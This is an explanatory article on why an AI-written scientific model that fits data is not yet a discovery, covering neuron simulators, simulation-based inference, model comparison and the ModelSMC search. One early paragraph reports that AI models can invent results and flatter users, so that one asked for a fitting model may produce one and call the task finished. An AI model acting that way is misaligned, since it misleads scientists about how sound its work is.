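# Why matching observations is not yet scientific discovery: the argument of three Tübingen researchers

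## What the authors claim and what they mean by a scientific model

A scientific model is a simplified representation of some part of the world, usually a set of equations or a computer program, that scientists use to explain what they have observed and predict what they have not yet observed. Until recently people wrote these models by hand, but AI systems can now write them too. In *Teaching AI to build scientific models*, an Anthropic guest post dated 6 November 2026, Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl argue that an AI-built model whose calculations match the observations is not yet a discovery.

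The word "model" is ambiguous here because AI developers also use it for their products. Anthropic's Claude, for example, is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes text and code. A language model can write a scientific model of a brain cell or an epidemic. The authors' claim is about the scientific model and what anyone may conclude when its numbers match observations.

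All three authors work in Tübingen, in south-west Germany, at the university and at the ELLIS Institute, a research centre for machine learning. Macke leads a university group called Machine Learning in Science, which builds probabilistic machine learning and AI tools for scientific discovery, above all in neuroscience. "Probabilistic" means that the tools return a range of possible answers, each with a probability attached, instead of one best answer. The authors take the same approach in their research on AI-built models. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026), which Macke and Gedon co-authored, treats the search for a model as drawing samples from a distribution of models "capable of explaining the data". This approach allows from the start that more than one model may fit.

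The three also hold grants from Anthropic's AI for Science programme, which began in May 2025 and gives researchers free Claude credits, according to Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026). Anthropic therefore published the post, sells the kind of tool it discusses, and supplies that tool to the authors free of charge. This is a reason to read their account of AI's usefulness with some care, but less of a reason to distrust their central claim, which if anything reduces the number of AI results that a company could advertise as discoveries.

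The claim is also consistent with what Anthropic has published elsewhere. When it introduced its science blog, Anthropic predicted that AI could compress decades of progress into a few years, but acknowledged that its models can invent results, flatter the user and get stuck on problems a specialist would find trivial. Flattery is the most relevant of these faults, because a system that tends to please its user will be inclined, when asked for a model that fits, to produce one and treat the task as finished.

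Another reason the claim matters more now than it would have twenty years ago is that software can generate and select models automatically. A biologist who spent two years on a model usually chose its equations from what was already known about the cell, and only then compared the output with the recordings. A good match was some evidence for the equations, because they could easily have failed to match. If a language model instead writes a thousand candidate models in a week and a program keeps the one that matches best, that match is partly a product of the selection. With enough candidates, one will match even if none of them resembles the cell.

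### A neuron as a worked case

The authors focus on mechanistic models, whose components represent parts and processes of the real system. A neuron is a good example because the Tübingen group studies such systems and a usable model of one can be written in one line.

Neurons signal by spikes, which are brief jumps in the voltage across the cell's outer membrane. In a standard laboratory experiment a physiologist injects a known electric current into the cell through a fine glass pipette and records the voltage. Current goes in and spikes come out, and the modeller wants to account for what happens in between. The simplest serious attempt, which neuroscientists call the leaky integrate-and-fire model, treats the membrane as a leaky container for electric charge:

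$$C\,\frac{dV}{dt} = -g\,(V - E) + I(t)$$

Here *V* is the voltage and *I(t)* is the current that the physiologist injects. *C* is the membrane's capacitance, the charge needed to raise the voltage by a given amount. *g* is the leak conductance, which measures how easily charge escapes through pores in the membrane, and *E* is the resting voltage, to which the cell returns without injected current. Whenever *V* reaches a threshold, the model registers a spike and *V* drops back to a reset value.

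Most of these symbols have a counterpart in the cell. The membrane is a thin fatty layer that stores charge, and the pores are proteins that let it out. A physiologist can estimate *C* and *g* using test currents too small to provoke a spike, and so can check them without relying on how well the model predicts spikes.

*C*, *g*, *E*, the threshold and the reset value are the model's parameters, its adjustable numbers. They stay fixed during a run, while the voltage changes. For example, a real cell could plausibly have a capacitance of 200 picofarads, a leak of 10 nanosiemens, a resting voltage and a reset value of −70 millivolts, and a threshold of −50 millivolts.

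Written as a program, the model becomes a simulator, which produces artificial data when run. The program divides time into short steps of, say, a tenth of a millisecond. In each step it subtracts the current leaking out from the current flowing in, calculates how far the difference moves the voltage, and checks whether the voltage has reached the threshold. With an input of 300 picoamperes, the voltage at first rises from its resting level by 1.5 millivolts per millisecond. By −60 millivolts the leak has grown to 100 picoamperes and the rise has slowed to 1 millivolt per millisecond. The voltage reaches the threshold after about 22 milliseconds, drops, and starts rising again, so the simulated cell spikes roughly 45 times a second. With only 150 picoamperes, the leak balances the input at −55 millivolts, which is below the threshold, so the cell never spikes. Simulators in research usually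 add some randomness, because a real neuron never responds in exactly the same way twice.

Fit is how closely this output matches the observations, and it depends on what the modeller chooses to compare. The integrate-and-fire model describes when a spike occurs but not its shape. It therefore fits the full voltage trace badly at every spike, yet it may reproduce the spike times in the same recording very well. A claim that a model "matches the data" is incomplete unless it specifies which data and what measure of fit.

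It is also easy to get a match for the wrong reason, even with a model this small. Suppose the physiologist has tested only one current, 300 picoamperes, and counted 45 spikes a second. The settings above reproduce that count, but so does a cell with half the leak (5 nanosiemens) and a capacitance of about 271 picofarads. The physiologist cannot tell the two cells apart from this one observation, although their membranes differ. At 150 picoamperes, the first cell is silent and the second fires about 17 times a second. A modeller who stopped at the first good match would have had at best an even chance of describing the right cell.

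### A network that predicts the same voltages

We can also train a neural network on the same recordings. Despite the name, its units are simple arithmetic operations, and none of them stands for anything inside the cell. The network takes in the last hundred milliseconds of injected current and predicts the next voltage. It has perhaps fifty thousand adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program repeatedly changes slightly to reduce the prediction error. After enough training, the network may well predict the voltage better than the integrate-and-fire model, including the shapes of the spikes.

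That is enough for an engineer who wants a fast substitute for a slow simulation and cares about little besides the error. But a scientist may also want to know about situations outside the recordings, such as what this cell would do if a drug closed half of its leak pores. In the mechanistic model, the scientist can represent the drug by changing *g* from 10 to 5 and running the program again with everything else unchanged. At 300 picoamperes, the model then produces about 62 spikes a second, up from 45. The network has no *g*. Its fifty thousand weights jointly reproduce the behaviour of the undrugged cell, and nobody knows which of them to change, or whether any change would correspond to the drug. The usual remedy is to record from drugged cells and train the network again, but then the answer comes from the experiment and the network only reproduces it.

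The figure of 62 might be wrong. The drug might affect other pores too, or the real cell might respond to the loss of its leak in a way the equation leaves out. But a wrong answer would be informative, because researchers could trace the error to a particular assumption about the membrane. This is the main argument for preferring mechanistic models, and it explains why a fit alone disappoints the people who build them, who want the model's parts to be right too.

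### How much of a model has to stand for something

The two sorts of model are less distinct than they appear in the example. In the integrate-and-fire model, the modeller adds by hand the rule that the voltage resets at −50 millivolts, because real neurons behave roughly as if they followed it. No component of a neuron monitors the voltage and resets it at that threshold.

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley had already built a better model in 1952, working on the giant nerve fibre of the squid. In their equations a rise in voltage lets sodium into the cell, which pushes the voltage up further. The sodium flow then shuts off while a slower outflow of potassium brings the voltage down again. Together the two flows produce the spike, so it doesn't have to be written in separately, and it has the right shape and very nearly the right speed of travel along the fibre.

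The Hodgkin-Huxley model is probably the most successful mechanistic model in neuroscience, and it supports the Tübingen researchers' argument well. Hodgkin and Huxley described the potassium flow with a quantity raised to the fourth power, as if four independent gates all had to open at once. Decades later, biologists established that the potassium channel does consist of four matching subunits. The sodium equation treats the processes that open and shut the channel as independent, but experiments in the 1970s showed that they are not. The equations fit the data very well even though only one of these parts corresponded to the cell, and nobody could tell from the fit which one it was. Hodgkin and Huxley cautioned in their 1952 paper that the success of their equations was not evidence for the molecular mechanism they had in mind.

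The principle behind the 2026 post is therefore an old one among modellers, but now a language model may write the equations. Hodgkin and Huxley knew which of their terms rested on measurement and which were guesses, since they had made the guesses. A scientist who receives forty lines of working code from a language model does not know this at first and has to work it out.

### The three steps

Anthropic's guest authors set out a three-step programme of constraining, building and interpreting models. Constraining a model means working out which parameter settings are consistent with the data. The group usually does this with simulation-based inference, which estimates the parameters from many runs of a simulator. Building a model means finding the equations themselves. A language model proposes candidates and revises them, as in ModelSMC, the algorithm that Wahl and colleagues introduced.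 Interpreting a fitted model means working out what it implies about the real system, in terms that scientists can use and test. Constraining comes before building because a sound set of equations with badly chosen parameters produces output just as poor as a mistaken set, so nobody can judge a candidate fairly before tuning it.

The post's headings compare constraining a model to splitting a bill, and building one to the same bill "one level up". The comparison suits the problem because the total on a restaurant bill doesn't show who ordered what, so diners can agree on the total and still disagree about their shares.

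The last section of the post is headed "Cells and scales". In neuroscience, the choice of scale determines what counts as a part. The single number *g* in the neuron model already stands for thousands of separate pores, and a model of a whole brain region may represent an entire cell by one number, its average firing rate. A modeller who keeps more detail soon has a great many parameters. One integrate-and-fire neuron has five. A circuit of a hundred such neurons, each connected to a tenth of the others, has five hundred neuron parameters and about a thousand connection strengths. An experimenter may have recordings from only ten of the cells, and very many settings of those roughly fifteen hundred parameters will reproduce them.

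## Step one: finding every parameter setting that matches the data

An optimiser, meaning a program that adjusts parameters until the error stops falling, would find one of those settings and stop. From a different starting point, it would probably find another that fits just as well. Neither run would show how many more exist. If a biologist looked up the strength of one connection in the result, the value would depend mostly on where the search happened to start.

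The same problem arises with far fewer than fifteen hundred parameters. For the single neuron that fires 45 times a second at 300 picoamperes, any leak below 15 nanosiemens can reproduce that rate when paired with the right capacitance. The second test, at 150 picoamperes, may not narrow the range much. If the neuron stays silent, the test rules out only leaks below 7.5 nanosiemens, and every value from there up to 15 is still possible.

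### One total and 331 ways to split it

To put numbers on the Anthropic post's comparison with a restaurant bill, suppose that three diners, Ana, Ben and Carla, owe 60 euros in total, and that each owes a whole number of euros between 10 and 30. Before the bill arrives, each diner could owe any of 21 amounts, which gives 9,261 combinations. Of these, 331 add up to 60 and so fit the bill perfectly, including 20-20-20 and 10-20-30.

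The total rules out more than 96 per cent of the combinations, but we learn very little from it about what any one diner owes. Ana could still owe any amount from 10 to 30 euros. If all the combinations were equally likely initially, the chance that she owes 20 euros rises from 4.8 to 6.3 per cent, and the chance that she owes 10 falls from 4.8 to 3.3 per cent. Someone who looked only at Ana's share would conclude that the bill was nearly useless as evidence.

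But the bill does fix how the three amounts relate to one another. Suppose Ana remembers that her order came to 15 euros. Only 16 splits are left, from 15 euros for Ben and 30 for Carla to 30 for Ben and 15 for Carla, and each extra euro for Ben means one less for Carla. Their combined share is therefore known exactly, although Ben's own share could still lie anywhere in a range of 15 euros.

Collecting more totals would not help. If the three ordered the same meals every week for a year, the same 331 splits would still match the bills. Likewise, repeating a laboratory recording averages out the noise but does not remove a trade-off between two parameters. Narrowing the possibilities requires a different kind of information, like Ana's memory of her order.

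### Bayes' rule for parameters

Counting splits works for a restaurant bill because each split either matches the total or does not. Scientific data are noisy, so a setting can match them more or less well, and some settings were more plausible than others from the start. Bayes' rule handles both complications:

$$p(\theta \mid x_o) = \frac{p(x_o \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(x_o)}$$

Here θ (theta) is a complete setting of the parameters and *x*ₒ is the observed data. The prior, *p*(θ), is the probability of each setting before anyone sees the data. The likelihood, *p*(*x*ₒ | θ), is the probability that the model would produce these data if θ were the true setting. Multiplying the two and dividing by the marginal likelihood, *p*(*x*ₒ), gives the posterior, *p*(θ | *x*ₒ), which is the probability of each setting given the data. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the data under the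 model, averaged over all its settings. It is the same for every θ, so here it only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one, but it matters much more when researchers compare whole models.

For the bill, each combination has a prior probability of 1 in 9,261. The likelihood is 1 for a combination that adds up to 60 and 0 for any other. Since 331 combinations add up to 60, the marginal likelihood is 331/9,261, and each of those combinations has a posterior probability of 1 in 331.

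All 331 splits have the same likelihood, so any preference among them comes from the prior. If we had assumed that friends tend to spend similar amounts, 20-20-20 would have been the most probable split and 10-20-30 much less probable, even though both match the bill equally well. This is fine if the assumption is sound. Biologists, for example, know roughly how leaky a membrane can be, and they should use that knowledge. But a posterior can be narrow because the prior was, so comparing the two helps show how much the data contributed.

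### From simulations to a posterior

Bayes' rule requires the likelihood, which nobody can calculate for most research simulators. For example, a neuron simulator might add a small random disturbance to the voltage every tenth of a millisecond. One second of simulated time then involves ten thousand random numbers, and the probability of seeing 45 spikes is a sum over every sequence of disturbances that leads to 45 spikes. But running the simulator once is quick, and simulation-based inference requires only such runs.

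*Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025), a practical guide from Macke's group and its collaborators, introduces the method with the example of a thrown ball. The force of the throw is always the same, but the angle is unknown, and a random tailwind and a small measuring error affect the recorded distance. The task is to work out the angle from a recorded distance of 13 metres.

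The researchers begin by drawing 1,000 angles from the prior, a bell curve cut off at 0 and 90 degrees. This step deserves more thought than it usually gets, because an angle with zero prior probability stays excluded, however well it would have fitted the data.

They then run the simulator once for each angle, which yields 1,000 pairs of an angle and a distance. An older technique, approximate Bayesian computation, would keep only the throws that landed close to 13 metres and look at their angles. This works for one distance, but the user has to choose a tolerance, and a strict one discards nearly all the simulations while a loose one makes the answer less precise. When a recording consists of hundreds of numbers, hardly any simulation comes close to all of them.

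The newer methods instead train a neural network on all the pairs. The network takes in a distance and returns a whole probability distribution over angles. Training adjusts its weights, φ, to make the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(\theta,x)\sim p(\theta,x)}\left[-\log q_\phi(\theta \mid x)\right]$$

For each simulated throw, the penalty is the negative logarithm of *q*, the probability that the network gave to the angle that actually produced the distance. These penalties are then averaged over all the throws. Suppose that, of the simulated throws landing near 13 metres, 60 per cent had a low angle and 40 per cent a high one. If the network gives the low angles a probability of 0.9, the penalty is small for the low throws but large for the high ones, and the average is 0.98. At 0.5 the average is 0.69, and it reaches its minimum, 0.67, at exactly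 0.6. The average penalty is therefore lowest when the network's probabilities match the true frequencies. Because the angles came from the prior and the distances from the simulator, those frequencies are the posterior.

The researchers then give the network the real observation, a throw of 13 metres. The network returns a distribution with two humps, one at low angles and one at high angles. Angles in between get almost no probability, because a ball thrown at those angles flies too far. A network trained to give a single estimate with a small average error would instead return an angle between the humps, which the observation makes very unlikely.

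The trained network also gives the posterior for 15 or 16 metres immediately, with no new simulations. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because the same initial simulations and training serve many observations. The alternative is to work in rounds, using a rough posterior for one observation to choose where to simulate next. This requires fewer simulations, which helps when each one takes a lot of computing, but the resulting network is specific to that observation.

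Before relying on the posterior, modellers run a posterior predictive check. They draw parameter settings from the posterior, run the simulator with each, and compare the simulated data with the real data. If throws at the inferred angles landed around 16 metres, there would be an error in the network or the simulator.

The check is necessary but rather weak. Suppose the method had found only the split 20-20-20 and missed the other 330. Simulated bills would still come to 60 euros every time, and the check would pass. To test whether a posterior is too narrow, modellers simulate data from known settings, run the inference on those data, and check that the region assigned 95 per cent probability contains the true setting 95 per cent of the time. It is also sensible to train the network more than once. *Probabilistic inference of homonymous and heteronymous recurrent inhibition in human muscles*,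 which estimates how strongly motor neurons in the human spinal cord dampen one another, repeated the training from different random starting points. The posteriors kept the same general form and varied most where they were already broad, as for the soleus, a calf muscle, at 40 per cent of maximum effort.

### The rhythm of a crustacean's stomach

Neuroscientists knew long before these methods matured that a circuit can produce the same behaviour in many ways. The standard demonstration uses the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about thirty neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of cell fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order, roughly once a second.

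Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004), in *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*, asked how precisely an animal must tune this circuit to produce the right rhythm. Their model had one neuron of each kind and seven connections. They chose a few versions of each neuron and a few strengths for each connection, then simulated every combination, more than 20 million circuits. They compared features such as the period of the rhythm and the length of the bursts with recordings from lobsters. About 450,000 circuits, or roughly 2 per cent, produced a rhythm within the range found in the animals.

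The spread among the successful circuits matters more than the 2 per cent figure, which depends on which strengths the researchers chose to try. Some pairs of circuits had nearly identical rhythms even though the same connection was many times stronger in one circuit than in the other. Prinz, Bucher and Marder concluded that healthy animals might differ considerably in these quantities. The comparison with the bill is imperfect here, because the bill has only one true split, whereas many of the settings may occur in different animals. A broad posterior can therefore mean either that the biologist has not measured enough or that there is no single value to find, and the width alone is not enough to tell which.

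A grid like this soon becomes impossible as the number of parameters grows. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2020) treats 31 quantities in the same circuit as unknown: eight membrane conductances in each of the three neurons, and the seven connection strengths. Trying five values of each would take almost 5 × 10²¹ simulations. Macke's group instead drew about 18 million settings at random from the prior. Only about one in a hundred produced a rhythm whose features they could all measure. They trained a neural network on those, then gave it the features of a recording from a real crab.

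The posterior again contained very different circuits with nearly the same rhythm. Because the researchers had the full distribution, they could also examine the settings between these circuits. They picked two distant settings and found a path between them along which the rhythm hardly changed, but a small step sideways off the path destroyed the rhythm. Similarly, moving five euros of the bill from Ben to Carla keeps the total the same, but adding five euros to either share changes it. Many settings fit, but the parameters in them constrain one another. Taken singly, most of the 31 parameters could vary widely, but once the researchers held the others fixed, each had a much narrower range, and some pairs could compensate for each other. These pairs give biologists testable hypotheses about how a living circuit might keep its rhythm when one of its parts changes.

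There is no exact answer against which to check the neural network's posterior for the crab circuit. Gonçalves and colleagues therefore first tried the method on a simple model of a visual neuron whose likelihood can be calculated, and the network's posterior agreed closely with one from an established sampling technique. In a harder version, the data consisted of 1,681 numbers, and more than one setting was correct because rotating the cell's preferred pattern by 180 degrees can leave its response unchanged. The network found the posterior's several peaks, while approximate Bayesian computation failed with the same number of simulations. This is good evidence that the method works on problems of that size, but somewhat weaker evidence that it works for the crab circuit, where a missed region of good settings would be hard to notice.

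The same study shows the benefit of amortised inference. Gonçalves and colleagues trained one network on an eight-parameter model of a potassium channel, flexible enough to imitate 350 published models. Each of these came with 55 measured features, and the trained network could turn any such set into a posterior in a single pass, whereas conventional fitting would have had to start again for each set.

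### What the methods of 2025 and 2026 have added

Some of the progress since then is in the networks themselves. In 2020 they were often normalising flows, which reshape a simple bell curve into the posterior. Newer ones use diffusion, the technique behind image generators, or transformers, the architecture of language models. In *Inverting Foundation Models of Brain Function with Simulation-Based Inference*, Bracher, Intes and Radev (2026) used flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into samples from the posterior in small steps. They compressed predicted maps of brain activity, which had 20,484 points at each moment, and then recovered six properties of the news headlines that had supposedly evoked the activity, such as how positive or how formal they were. Training took between 10,000 and 20,000 simulated examples.

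For slow simulators, even that can be too many. NPE-PFN, a method from 2025, needs no training for the individual problem. It uses TabPFN, a network that its developers had already trained to make predictions from tables of data, and gives it the simulated pairs as another table. Wahl and colleagues adapted NPE-PFN for ModelSMC because it works well with few simulations and because their algorithm must evaluate a new simulator every time the language model rewrites the code. Training a network for each one would have made the search very slow.

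*Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (May 2026) addresses another practical limit. As its title indicates, the method covers simulators in which some parameters vary smoothly and others take only separate values. In a neural circuit, for example, the strength of a connection would vary smoothly, while the number of connections between two cells would be a whole number.

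Applying a network trained on small datasets to a large one is also difficult. Sun, Fang and Nicholls (2026), in *Sample-Size Extrapolation in Simulation-Based Inference via Statistical Scaling*, point out that the posterior should narrow as observations accumulate, usually in proportion to one over the square root of their number. A network trained only on datasets of 5 to 20 observations has to extrapolate this narrowing. Errors in the posterior's centre also become more serious, because if the posterior becomes five times narrower and its centre is off by the same amount, the error is five times larger relative to the stated uncertainty. Sun and colleagues build the expected narrowing into their method, take the approximate centre from a conventional statistical estimate, and use the network only for the remaining corrections. On six standard test problems, their method came closer to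 the reference posterior than the other methods they tested, at both 50 and 100 observations.

Sun and colleagues also tested the method on problems that violate its assumptions, and found that the built-in structure could fail. In one problem, parameters trade off along a ridge. In another, several separate solutions remain no matter how many observations are added. Modellers of neural circuits should expect such cases. Better networks can describe the 331 splits faster and with fewer simulations, but no network can reduce their number, because the data don't contain the information needed to do so.

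### When the simulator itself is wrong

The posterior gives the probability of each setting on the assumption that the simulator, with some setting, produced the data. Deistler and colleagues call it misspecification when no setting makes the simulations resemble the observations, and warn that it can severely distort the results.

A bill for 95 euros would be such a case, since three diners who owe at most 30 euros each cannot reach that total. Applying Bayes' rule exactly would expose the contradiction, because every combination would have a likelihood of zero. But a neural network trained only on totals between 30 and 90 euros gives no warning when someone enters 95. It still returns a distribution, perhaps a narrow one near 30-30-30. A posterior predictive check easily catches this mistake, because no simulated bill reaches 95 euros.

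Errors are more troublesome when a wrong parameter setting can compensate for them. Suppose a physiologist sets the current to 300 picoamperes, but a tenth of it escapes around the pipette and only 270 enter the cell. The simulator assumes that all 300 do. The cell has a capacitance of 200 picofarads and a leak of 10 nanosiemens, and it fires 37 times a second. If the leak is the only unknown, inference will give a value of about 12 nanosiemens, because a cell with that leak and the full current would also fire 37 times a second.

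More data then make the posterior more confident in the wrong value. Suppose the spike count varies by about two from one second to the next. After one second of recording, the posterior puts the leak at 12 with a standard deviation of roughly 0.4, so the true value of 10 is almost five standard deviations away. After a hundred seconds, the standard deviation is 0.04 and the true value is nearly fifty standard deviations away. The arithmetic resembles that of the network errors Sun and colleagues analyse, but here even a perfect network would give the same wrong answer, because that answer is the correct posterior for a simulator whose current is wrong.

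The posterior predictive check doesn't help either, at least while it uses the same recording. Simulated cells with a leak of 12 fire 37 times a second at 300 picoamperes, as the real cell does. By Deistler and colleagues' definition, the simulator is not misspecified for this observation, because one of its settings matches. The error shows up only when the physiologist tries another current. At a nominal 250 picoamperes, the fitted model fires 18 times a second and the real cell fires 23 times. The same can happen when the simulator has the wrong mechanism, if its parameters are flexible enough to compensate.

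Bracher and colleagues measured what happens when a network receives data that differ from its training data. They had two language models, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemma 4, write headlines with prescribed properties, and passed both sets through the same program for predicting brain activity. Networks trained on one model's headlines recovered the properties less well from the other's. Training on both sets gave the most even results. The researchers could measure the drop in performance because they had prescribed the properties themselves, but a neuroscientist who applies a network trained on simulations to a real brain usually has no known answers to compare with.

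Modellers can partly remedy this by adding an explicit allowance for differences between the simulator and reality, which normally widens the posterior, or by calibrating the method on a few real cases in which somebody has measured the parameters independently. These remedies make the stated uncertainty more realistic, but they do not add what the simulator is missing. A modeller who finds that the fitted neuron fails at 250 picoamperes still has to work out that current is escaping and write that into the equations.

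## Step two: having a language model write and revise the models

When the modeller adds the escaping current to the equations, the result is a second simulator. It has a parameter that the first one lacks, so searching through the first simulator's settings could not have produced it. The modeller may soon have a third simulator, in which the pipette is fine and the cell fires slowly because its membrane has an extra kind of pore. Each simulator's posterior is calculated on the assumption that the simulator is correct, so the posteriors do not help the modeller choose between them.

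Anthropic's guest authors call this the bill "one level up". The earlier arithmetic assumed that three people ate and that the 60 euros paid only for food. Suppose nobody is sure of either assumption. The restaurant may have added a 10-euro service charge, so that the food came to 50 euros, or a fourth friend may have eaten and left early. As before, each diner owes a whole number of euros between 10 and 30.

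| Account of the bill | Possible combinations | Combinations that match | Marginal likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three diners | 9,261 | 331 | 3.6% | 51% |
| Three diners and a service charge | 9,261 | 231 | 2.5% | 36% |
| Four diners | 194,481 | 1,771 | 0.9% | 13% |

The last column is based on equal prior probabilities for the three accounts. All three can match the bill exactly, so comparing their best fits cannot separate them. The marginal likelihood can, because it is the share of an account's combinations that give the right total. Four diners can reach 60 euros in more than five times as many ways as three diners can, but they can also reach every other total from 40 to 120, and nearly all of their combinations miss 60. This counts against the fourth friend but does not rule him out. The leading account is only slightly more likely than not.

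### Scoring a whole model

For a simulator with continuous parameters, the average over the prior becomes an integral:

$$p(x_o \mid m) = \int p(x_o \mid \theta, m)\,p(\theta \mid m)\,d\theta$$

Suppose one model gives the data a likelihood of 0.9 over 10 per cent of its prior and zero elsewhere. Its marginal likelihood is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A second model gives a likelihood of 0.5 over 40 per cent of its prior and zero elsewhere, so its marginal likelihood is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The first model has the better best fit but the lower marginal likelihood, because it matches the data only after fine tuning.

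The prior on the parameters therefore affects the ranking as much as the equations do. If a biologist had good independent reasons to rule out three quarters of the first model's settings, and all of those were failures, the successful tenth would make up 40 per cent of the remainder. The first model's score would rise to 0.36 and it would win, even though its code had not changed.

Cosmology provides a real example of the same effect. Lehman, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ENFR*, compared models of dark energy using data from DESI, a survey that maps galaxies to measure how the universe has expanded. In the standard model the strength of dark energy is constant, and in a more flexible one it can change over time. The flexible model contains the standard one as a special case, so its best fit cannot be worse. Yet the data were about five times more probable under the standard model, which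 had a log marginal likelihood of −13.99, against −15.63 for the flexible one.

Those figures came from nested sampling, a conventional technique that needs a likelihood it can evaluate. Most research simulators do not have one. Lehman and colleagues instead train a neural network to distinguish simulated data from samples of a reference distribution whose density is known. On the DESI data, their estimates agreed with the conventional ones to within 0.4. They estimate the marginal likelihood itself, while most learned methods estimate only the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods. Posterior probabilities across a set of candidates always add up to one, so a poor model can receive nearly all of the probability if the others are worse. With the marginal likelihood itself, researchers can also test whether the observed data would be surprising even under the most probable model.

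### Choosing from a menu

Programs that search for equations are much older than language models. In 2009, Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson evolved formulas by mutating and recombining them and keeping the ones that fitted best. A 2016 method starts with a library of possible terms and uses a regression that sets most of their coefficients to zero. Both work well when the equation is short and somebody has chosen the right building blocks. Language-model agents have since performed considerably better. *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), an account of work at Tsinghua University by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that an agent system called SRHarness recovered the exact formula in 93.69 per cent of cases on a standard test and 72.97 per cent on an anonymised one. The same group built a second test, MechBench, which also covers the mechanism that produces a law. OpenAI's Codex agent, running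 GPT-5.6 Sol, recovered the law in 35 per cent of its core cases and the mechanism in only 13.75 per cent.

Macke's group first treated choosing a simulator as selecting components from a list. In *Simultaneous identification of models and parameters of scientific simulators* (2023), Cornelius Schröder and Macke trained a network to infer which components a simulator should contain, together with their parameters, and tried it on published recordings from monkeys and mice. In *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control* (2026), Gloeckler, Manzano-Patrón and colleagues extended this approach to much larger lists. Their method, PRISM, represents a model as a row of ones and zeros that records which components are present. One part of the network estimates the probability of each row, and another estimates the parameters of the components that are present.

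PRISM also lets the user choose how strongly to favour simple models. Before training, the researchers define a range of priors over models, from ones that favour few components to ones that allow many, and the user can move along this range afterwards without retraining. In one demonstration, the true curve had two components and the network was given noisy points from it up to *x* = 10. At the simple setting it proposed a formula with two components, and at the complex setting one with nine. Both settings fitted the observed points. Beyond *x* = 10, the complex models strayed further from the true curve and differed more from one another, but the data up to that point would not have shown this.

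Gloeckler and colleagues first tested PRISM on an invented family of formulas. After 24 hours of training, its predictions were close to the best possible with up to about a billion models, and got worse beyond that. They then used it on brain scans that track the movement of water, to infer how many bundles of nerve fibres cross at a point and in which directions they run. PRISM did better on these scans than an earlier method that fitted each candidate model separately.

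A menu makes the resulting probabilities easier to trust, because the prior is written down and everyone can see which models were considered. But it can contain only what somebody thought of in advance. If nobody listed "current escapes around the pipette" among the components, PRISM would spread its probability over the other models and never suggest checking the seal.

### How ModelSMC revises a population of programs

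With ModelSMC, Wahl and colleagues replace the menu with whatever code a language model can write. The target is again a posterior, now over programs:

$$p(m \mid x_o) \propto p(x_o \mid m)\,p(m)$$

The unusual part is the prior, *p*(*m*), which is the probability that the language model would write program *m* for this task without having seen the data. Nobody can calculate it or write it down. It will favour mechanisms common in the scientific literature, since the language model learned from that literature.

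The search adapts sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical method that represents a probability distribution by a set of weighted guesses called particles. In ordinary uses, a particle might be a possible position of an aircraft, and a statistician would use between a hundred and a hundred thousand particles. In ModelSMC, a particle is a complete simulator with its weight and some written comments on its performance. The main experiments used 50 particles and 15 rounds.

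Each round begins with a check on how evenly the weight is spread. If *w*ᵢ is the weight of particle *i* and the weights add up to one, the effective sample size is

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i^2}$$

Four particles with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If the weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, their squares add up to 0.52 and the effective sample size is 1.92, so the four particles carry about as much information as two. ModelSMC resamples when the effective sample size falls below a chosen threshold. In effect, it lays the weights end to end on a line of length one and places four evenly spaced marks along it from a random starting point. Each particle gets one copy for each mark on its segment. The particle with weight 0.7 will get two or three copies, and at least one of the others will disappear.

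Next, each particle has an 80 per cent chance of passing unchanged into the new round. Otherwise the language model rewrites it. With 50 particles this gives about ten new programs a round, or 150 in a run. Copying a program requires no new simulations, but each new program needs thousands before it can be scored.

For a rewrite, the language model receives a description of the scientific system, the task, and the program's required inputs and outputs, along with the code of up to three of the particle's ancestors and the comments on each. In the neuron experiment, the model is instructed to make only one or two targeted changes at a time. The ancestors' code and comments can thus show that the parent had a channel the grandparent lacked, and how the score changed between them.

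The new program then runs many times, with parameters drawn from the prior, and TabPFN, the pretrained network for tables that the group also uses to estimate posteriors, turns the results into an estimate of the likelihood. Averaging over the parameters gives the marginal likelihood for each observation. The weight is the product over all *M* observations, rescaled so that the weights of the population add up to one:

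$$\tilde{w}_i = \prod_{j=1}^{M} p(x_o^j \mid m_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{\tilde{w}_i}{\sum_{k}\tilde{w}_k}$$

Because the probabilities of the observations are multiplied together, small advantages grow quickly. If one program makes each of ten recordings 1.5 times as probable as another program does, it receives 58 times the weight. A population of programs can therefore collapse onto one or two of its members within a few rounds.

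Settings drawn from the prior often have almost no likelihood, so for the neuron and kidney experiments the researchers computed the average from settings drawn from an estimated posterior instead. This oversamples the good settings, and the standard correction is to multiply each likelihood by the setting's prior density divided by its posterior density. The formula in the appendix has this fraction upside down, which is probably a misprint. A program that followed it would reverse the earlier comparison, because the two models that should score 0.09 and 0.20 would get 9 and 1.25, and the finely tuned one would score higher.

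In the last part of the round, the language model comments on the new program. It uses the code and the numerical results to produce a main diagnosis and list up to two problems, each with a severity, a place in the code and a suggested repair. If the program crashed or ran for too long, the comments also include the error message so that a later rewrite can fix the problem. For example, the numerical results might show that a simulated cell fires too often, and the comments can add that the potassium current shuts off too early and give the line of code responsible.

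### When the weights are probabilities

Wahl and colleagues prove that an idealised version of ModelSMC is consistent. Take any bounded quantity φ that one can compute from a program, such as 1 if it contains a certain ion channel and 0 if it does not. As the number of particles *N* grows, its weighted average over the population approaches its average under the true posterior:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\varphi(m_i) \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}\left[\varphi(m) \mid x_o\right]$$

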